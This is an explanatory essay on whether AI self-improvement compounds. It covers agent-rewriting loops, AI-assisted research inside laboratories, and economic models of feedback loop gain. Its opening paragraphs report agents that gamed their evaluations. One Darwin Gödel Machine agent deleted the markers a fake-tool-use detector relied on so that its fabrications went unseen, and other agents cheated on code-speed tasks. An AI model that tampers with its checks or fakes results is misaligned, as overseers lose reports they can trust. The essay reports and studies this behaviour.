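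The clearest case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its base model sometimes made up the results of tools it hadn't used, such as a report that all the software tests had passed. The researchers set up a run to reduce this behaviour, using a detector that relied on special markers. The agent's code added these markers whenever it really used a tool, so finding them in the model's own text meant that the model was faking. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The faking continued, but the detector could no longer detect it. Another agent made real progress but scored 1.67 out of 2, so it ranked below the agent that had removed the markers. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

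AIDE² had better results, probably in part because of its private grades. About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. On separate tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, Srikanth and colleagues counted a solution as cheating if most of its speed-up vanished, or the code crashed, in real use. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent. The loop had never selected for less cheating. The fall is encouraging, but the estimate is not very precise, because the difference is only about nine solutions out of 38.

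A loop's scores can also be misleading without any cheating, because a loop that tries many changes and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick changes that scored well by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how far the final program's score on the selection tasks exceeded its accuracy on fresh ones. The excess was 13 to 20 points when the loop repeatedly used 16 selection tasks, and 1 to 5 points with 256. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), a loop without a separate test for accepting changes reached 100% on its own tasks and did 33 points worse on new ones.

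Errors of this size are larger than many of the gains researchers hope to detect. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same methods work in some studies and fail in others, and these errors may help explain why. They matter more in a loop than in a single experiment, because a change accepted by luck becomes the starting point for the next round.

### Why the gains level off

A scaffold can only organize what the base model can do. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 20% of its attempts, and the scaffold can recognize a correct answer. Five attempts then succeed about 67% of the time and twenty about 99% of the time, after which more attempts add almost nothing. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, repeated attempts don't help. Better tools and memory can raise the chance of success on each attempt, so the limit can shift somewhat. For example, AIDE²'s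 final agent on the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash beat the original agent on the much stronger Claude Fable 5 at programming contests, with the same budget. But each such change can fix a given weakness only once.

*The Trinity* (2026) improved an agent's modules and training tasks over four rounds while keeping the base model fixed. The agent's average score on unseen benchmarks rose by 22 points, with about 15.6 of them coming from the first round and 6.4 from the next three combined.

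The benchmark sets another limit. *DarwinX* (2026) raised an agent's score on a set of web tasks from 43.5% to 93.0% without changing the model. The resulting agent can gain at most seven more points on those tasks, however good it is at improving itself. Scores near the maximum are also a poor guide to which agent the loop should build on, because two agents that solve nearly every task score about the same even if one is much better.

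Removing the first limit means retraining the model, which is far more expensive. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that retrained a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. In each of four rounds, eight coding agents tried different ways to train it further. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest and placed eighth out of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

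This is impressive automated research, but it didn't test compounding. The newly trained model didn't take over the research. Every round restarted from the same base model, and only the notes on what to try next carried over. Shi and colleagues chose this design because building on earlier results had also carried forward unnoticed errors, which made it impossible to tell which changes helped.

Their system also ran into the limits of a fixed measure. Some candidates raised the internal test score to a record 0.93 to 0.94, while the contest score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then revised its search policy to look for changes that raised the contest score even if they lowered the internal score. It could do this only because it had the contest score as a second, more trustworthy source of feedback.

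Another response is to let the evaluator change too. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore evolves evaluators alongside the agents they score, while holding the scoring rule constant within each stage. The method beat an earlier self-improving system on two coding benchmarks. Its agents also got better at writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark could score directly.

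Advice has the same difficulty as paper writing, so this approach is the most relevant one for an advisory system. But it is harder to check for advice than for coding tasks, where tests show whether a new evaluator is better than the old one. The ministry could not check a new evaluator for its grain adviser until the harvests came in.

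## AI systems doing AI research inside the laboratories

Unlike rewriting a scaffold, training a better base model takes enormous computing power and, so far, a large staff, so most of this work happens inside a few AI laboratories. Agents there write code, run experiments and track down bugs, while people choose the projects and decide what goes into the next model. The companies have published a lot about how much work their agents do, but much less about how much that work speeds up development of the next model.

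### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote. The eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its value. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned a person to it for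 that long, so the fixes didn't save four years of research.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

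Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. They are still good evidence that the models got much better at this kind of work.

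### The 97% result

Anthropic's most striking research result concerns whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score runs from a floor, the weak model's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that recovers half of the gap would bring the strong model to 70%.

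Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. In the example, these results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They ran for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers worked, but the computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

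People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. More importantly, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind Anthropic sells and uses. If a method works on test models but not on production models, it doesn't improve the next Claude or the agents that do the next round of research.

Poor transfer could also mean that the agents had partly fitted their method to the particular models and scoring rule, much as self-rewriting agents can do very well on their own tasks and worse on new ones. Large training runs are expensive, so laboratories have to try many ideas on small models. Knowing which of those results will hold up at full scale is a valuable research skill, and the 97% doesn't measure it.

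### OpenAI's research intern and RSI Index

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that it had succeeded in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that this system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

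By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. Running time doesn't measure output, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects research progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

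Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) had introduced an "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement. It combines internal tests based on real research, such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up low-level code for chips, and improving another model. OpenAI listed four tests alongside the overall index for its three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and their predecessor.

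| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The PostTrainBench score comes from a "Lite" version of a public benchmark. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

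Despite its name, the RSI Index measures skill at research tasks, not whether improvement is recursive. Sol's lead of 16.2 points over GPT-5.5 shows that it is a better research assistant, but not how much sooner OpenAI will finish Sol's successor. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Sol post-trained Luna autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. This presumably saved the staff a lot of work, but it does not show recursive improvement either. A recursive process needs each model to help build one that is better at research than itself, and Luna is a weaker model than Sol and about level with GPT-5.5 on the index.

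OpenAI also rates its models against formal risk thresholds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR (2026) judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* (2026) that OpenAI has since given its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a High rating.

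### Amdahl's law

A laboratory can automate most of its work and still not speed up very much. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 writing code and running experiments, and 10 choosing the direction and judging the results. If agents could do the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. If they did that work ten times faster, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 days, a speed-up of only about 5.3 times.

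This is Amdahl's law from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Anthropic has already run into this effect. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

The eightfold rise in code also looks odd under Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa points out in a LessWrong post that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. So either the other work also got faster, or engineers now do less of it for each piece of code. In the second case, a line of code in 2026 may represent less progress than a line did in 2024.

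Automating the rest of a research project makes faster human decisions more valuable. If decisions take up 10 days of a 100-day project, making them twice as fast saves 5 days. If agents did all the other work instantly, the same improvement would cut the project from 10 days to 5 and double the pace of research. Human judgement would then limit that pace, as would computing power, because experiments still take time to run on chips.

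The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. If experiments become very cheap, a team that used to pick one idea out of five can try all five, and needs less judgement. But this won't help much with full-scale training runs, which are too expensive to repeat for every idea.

### Whether model progress has sped up

Output per engineer matters for compounding only if the models improve faster. The best evidence that they do is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

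METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central estimate, based on Anthropic's own index of many benchmarks, was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

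METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overestimation may explain part of the difference between twelvefold productivity and twofold progress, but under Amdahl's law the difference would be large even if every estimate were accurate.

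METR's findings make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether the gains compound, because compounding requires a larger improvement from the same resources, and laboratories now spend far more on running agents. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for internal coding agents and similar purposes grew 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, some of its acceleration came from spending more on research.

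A doubled rate could also be a one-time increase, after which progress continues at the new speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound, and estimating how likely that is requires an economic model that converts productivity gains into a loop gain.

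Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this is a drawback. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

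### Research questions without a score

Agents have done best on tasks with a predefined scoring method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such method. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

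Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a model that works with tables has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for chips.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

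The agents erred mainly when an idea wasn't working. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration, but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. One of its graders called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

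The agents had good criticism available. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognizes good research or rejects everything.

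A second run of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, although it found a dataset containing a real-world change. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold after some pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single example and changed many rules without fixing the main problems. The loops that successfully rewrite agents can score each change on many tasks, whereas Fable 5 had only a few long runs to learn from.

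Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These problems would matter more if the papers had been borderline. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, as the researcher, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A more serious limit is that nobody knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research of this kind.

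In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own topics and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers thought the papers were good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

None of these tests directly contradicts METR's findings. METR studied unreleased Anthropic models working alongside skilled people who chose the direction of the research. Agents that fail when left alone with a research question for six days can still save those people a lot of time.

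### Will research judgement improve?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They take recursive self-improvement seriously, but argue that most attempts to measure progress towards it cover only verifiable tasks. Their evidence includes the two rejected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to study. The papers support the claim that there is a gap, but to show that it is growing, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests with successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

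The difficulty of checking results may be only part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game and could write down what they had learned. The models were no better after 30 tries, even though it is easy to see how well a player has done.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

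These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked them for the researcher's mistakes. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of all decisions were wrong turns, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 31% of the time. Wrong turns would need to make up more than two thirds of all decisions for it to have the better suggestion more than half the time.

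That would make it a poor replacement for the researcher, but it could still be a useful adviser if the researcher can tell which suggestions to take. The test is the closest thing in the laboratories' evidence to a test of advice, and it shares one of the main difficulties of judging advice. The judge could see where the researcher's choice led but had to guess how the model's suggestion would have worked out, because nobody had tried it.

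One of Anthropic's two replies to the objection that choosing the right problems matters most is that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart. Most progress in between, it argues, comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Because each person can direct much more of this work, Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement.

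This reply supports a large acceleration better than it supports compounding. If people still set directions, which is 5% of the work, and do it no faster, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 20 times. Near that limit, a better Claude would add almost nothing. For the gains to continue, AI has to speed up the remaining 5% or make it less necessary.

The other reply is that research judgement may be one more skill that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is some evidence for this, though it comes from the moments that favour the models. Anthropic also admits that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

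Laboratories can collect more feedback on research judgement than is available for most kinds of strategic judgement. Thousands of research sessions end within hours or days, and developers could train a model on which decisions turned out well. They could also run the experiments that the researcher passed over. A ministry can't rerun a harvest to test a different grain policy, so a model could become much better at judging experiments without improving much as an adviser on grain.

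## The 2026 economic model: how strong the feedback loop must be

The recent speed-up at Anthropic could be a one-time increase or the start of a lasting acceleration. The answer depends on whether better AI helps researchers enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reduce this comparison to a single number. They ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that its growth rate would keep rising even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same.

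### Building the feedback loop

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers find 0.5% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. The model connects six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability takes half as much training computation |
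| Ȧ | The amount by which A improves in a year |
| L | Human research labour |
| C | AI capability |
| T | Training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model |
| R | Research effort, which combines people, AI and experiments |

ε(C, A) is the elasticity of capability (C) with respect to algorithmic efficiency (A), or the percentage by which C rises when A rises by 1%.

The 2026 model builds on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly improvement in methods (Ȧ) depends on the number of researchers (L) and the current level of methods (A). Good methods can help researchers find new ones, but researchers also use up the easy discoveries. If the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A only doubles the yearly improvement, so the growth rate halves unless the laboratory hires more people. This elasticity is well below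 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

The next step lets AI do some of the research. Better algorithms raise capability, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along this path gives its strength. If a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and each 1% rise in C raises Ȧ by 0.3%, the path contributes 0.6. Adding the direct effect of A on its own improvement gives the total elasticity:

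total elasticity = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

With the figures above, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. A 1% rise in A then raises the yearly improvement by 1.1%, so the growth rate rises too, even with no new researchers or chips. If the sum were exactly 1, growth would be exponential at a constant rate, and if it were below 1, the growth rate would fall over time.

Compounding is much easier to achieve, because it requires only a total elasticity above 0. In the earlier example of slow compounding, the index rose by 10% and the next gain was 5% larger, which is an elasticity of about 0.5.

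### The 15% threshold

To apply the model to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI and experimental computing power into research effort, R. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes:

return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The product on the left is the loop gain. The return to research is ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)), so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

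The 2026 model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The natural logarithm of C is the ECI score. In a regression on Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. If better algorithms are interchangeable with more training compute, ε(C, A) is also 6.5.

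The remaining value is ε(R, C), the extra research effort from one more ECI point. The loop gain is 1 × 6.5 × ε(R, C), which exceeds 1 if ε(R, C) is above about 0.15. Gaining another point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, and with a return of 1, sustaining the pace after that takes roughly 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates if the new point raises research effort by more than this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised research productivity by more than about 15%.

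The best available comparison suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold productivity gain. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds about 9%, and the loop gain is about 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. The loop would reach the threshold only if the same 16 points had made research about 12 times as productive.

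### Growth below the threshold

With a loop gain of 0.56, feedback would still multiply the growth from outside inputs by about 2.3. Suppose that hiring researchers and running more experiments would by themselves raise algorithmic efficiency by 10% a year. The better AI that results adds 5.6 percentage points, the AI improvements from that add another 3.1, and so on, for a total approaching 10% / (1 − 0.56), or about 23% a year. Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this multiplier. It is derived here from their figures, assuming constant elasticities and fixed training compute, and it ignores how long each round of improvement takes.

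If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow. But the multiplier rises steeply as the loop gain approaches 1, reaching 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A laboratory could therefore see very fast progress without passing the threshold, as long as it kept adding people and chips.

As a rough comparison, METR's October findings at Anthropic imply that progress was 1.9 times the old pace, and would have been about 1.2 times without AI's extra help. The ratio is a multiplier of about 1.6, which would correspond to a loop gain of 0.37. The true loop gain is probably higher, because the old rate already included some help from AI and the recent feedback may not have had its full effect yet.

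In practice, training compute won't stay fixed either. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and those make the next models more capable. These economic loops add to the research loop, so their combined strength could exceed 1 even if the research loop stayed at 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for this case but haven't yet estimated it.

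### How far to trust the 9%

The 9% may be too high because it relies on the staff's own fourfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. That estimate is also of the productivity gain from Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain in capability is for Opus 4.8.

A fourfold gain in labour productivity also doesn't quadruple research effort, because experiments need chips as well as people. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, in line with one estimate of its share of the cost of developing models, that gain raises research effort by only about 59%, or 2.9% per ECI point. The loop gain then falls from 0.56 to about 0.19.

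However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 17%, the last eight must have multiplied it by about 3.4, which would put recent progress at the threshold. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer internal model had doubled their productivity again within a few months. If the reports were accurate and that model scored less than 4.5 points above its predecessor, the loop gain would have been above 1.

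The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5 to 10 times. The loop gain for each, with all their other values unchanged, is:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small-scale pretraining) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (frontier-scale pretraining) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
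| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The tenfold estimate would put the loop above the threshold without any change in how much AI helps researchers. But it is the newest estimate, and if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, as the surge in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests, the return is lower than the table shows.

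So the calibration is weak evidence that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, and we can't use it to predict how soon that might change. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

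### The case for a software intelligence explosion

In 2025, several researchers argued that the threshold might be easy to pass once AI could do all of AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) both start from full automation. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, without more chips.

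Under full automation, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. The product of the two elasticities, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate as 0.56, then becomes 1, and the loop gain equals the return to research. Acceleration requires only that software efficiency more than doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

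Most published estimates of this return are near or above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other work gives 1.89 for language models and 0.83 for computer chess. With a return of 1.2, doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient, so the supply of AI researchers more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner.

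This is a serious argument, but it applies to a stage that AI research hasn't reached. It also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model drops that assumption and the premise of full automation. In this model, an explosion requires AI to learn new research tasks quickly enough and to need less and less computation for the tasks it can already do. If AI learns new tasks too slowly, the work that still needs people limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If its efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

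For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress affected the results most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

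The high return for new tasks comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This estimate is probably too optimistic for research judgement. Agents that could do days of engineering have failed to recognise that an approach isn't working, a judgement that may take a researcher only a minute.

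The efficiency return is fragile too, because Tadepalli counts only staff as research input. If staff and experimental computing matter equally, and computing has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return falls from 1.07 to about 0.94.

Tadepalli's results are compatible with a current loop gain of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's AI helps, while Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually accelerate as automation continued. The loop could be too weak for that now but become strong enough later.

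### Will experiments hold research back?

Even perfect AI researchers would have to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory's staff think of 100 promising ideas a month and have enough chips to test them all. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. It may choose better ideas or design tests that need less computing power, but if neither helps much, computing power limits progress however many AI researchers the laboratory has.

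The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not for long if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with an elasticity below 1, an intelligence explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find so quickly that human research would accelerate without any help from AI. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

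Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per researcher. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to frontier scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

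The evidence can't settle which estimate is right. It consists of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. The number of frontier experiments therefore hardly varied in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

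Spending more on AI agents that do research may also have quickly diminishing returns. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares people and agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. When people do the work, each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500. In preliminary runs, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but people became better value once spending reached a point somewhere between $0 and $3,000. If this pattern holds more widely, running ten times as many agents would add much less than ten times as much research. However, this is only one task, and better models might keep finding improvements for longer.

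AI may also improve only some of the algorithms used in training. This would cause a burst of progress that, by the logic of Amdahl's law, would fade unless AI began to improve the others. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts, especially where results are easy to check.

### Algorithms that need scale

Compute could also limit progress because some algorithms work much better in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all those tested together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

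Two changes whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the difference. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers used in current language models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reached 352 times at the scale of frontier training in 2023. The second change, a better balance between model size and amount of data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the team could reconstruct.

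Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so the 352 figure depends on extrapolating far beyond that scale. The smaller gains at small scale are more reliable because the researchers measured them directly.

Scale-dependent progress could break the feedback loop when training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If training compute (T) stays at 100, improving algorithms (A) from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 200 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms has then fallen from 1 to 0, which reduces the loop gain to 0 as well.

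Scale dependence also makes the return to research harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but only because the models get larger. They remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Historical growth rates may therefore include gains that researchers with fixed computing power couldn't reproduce.

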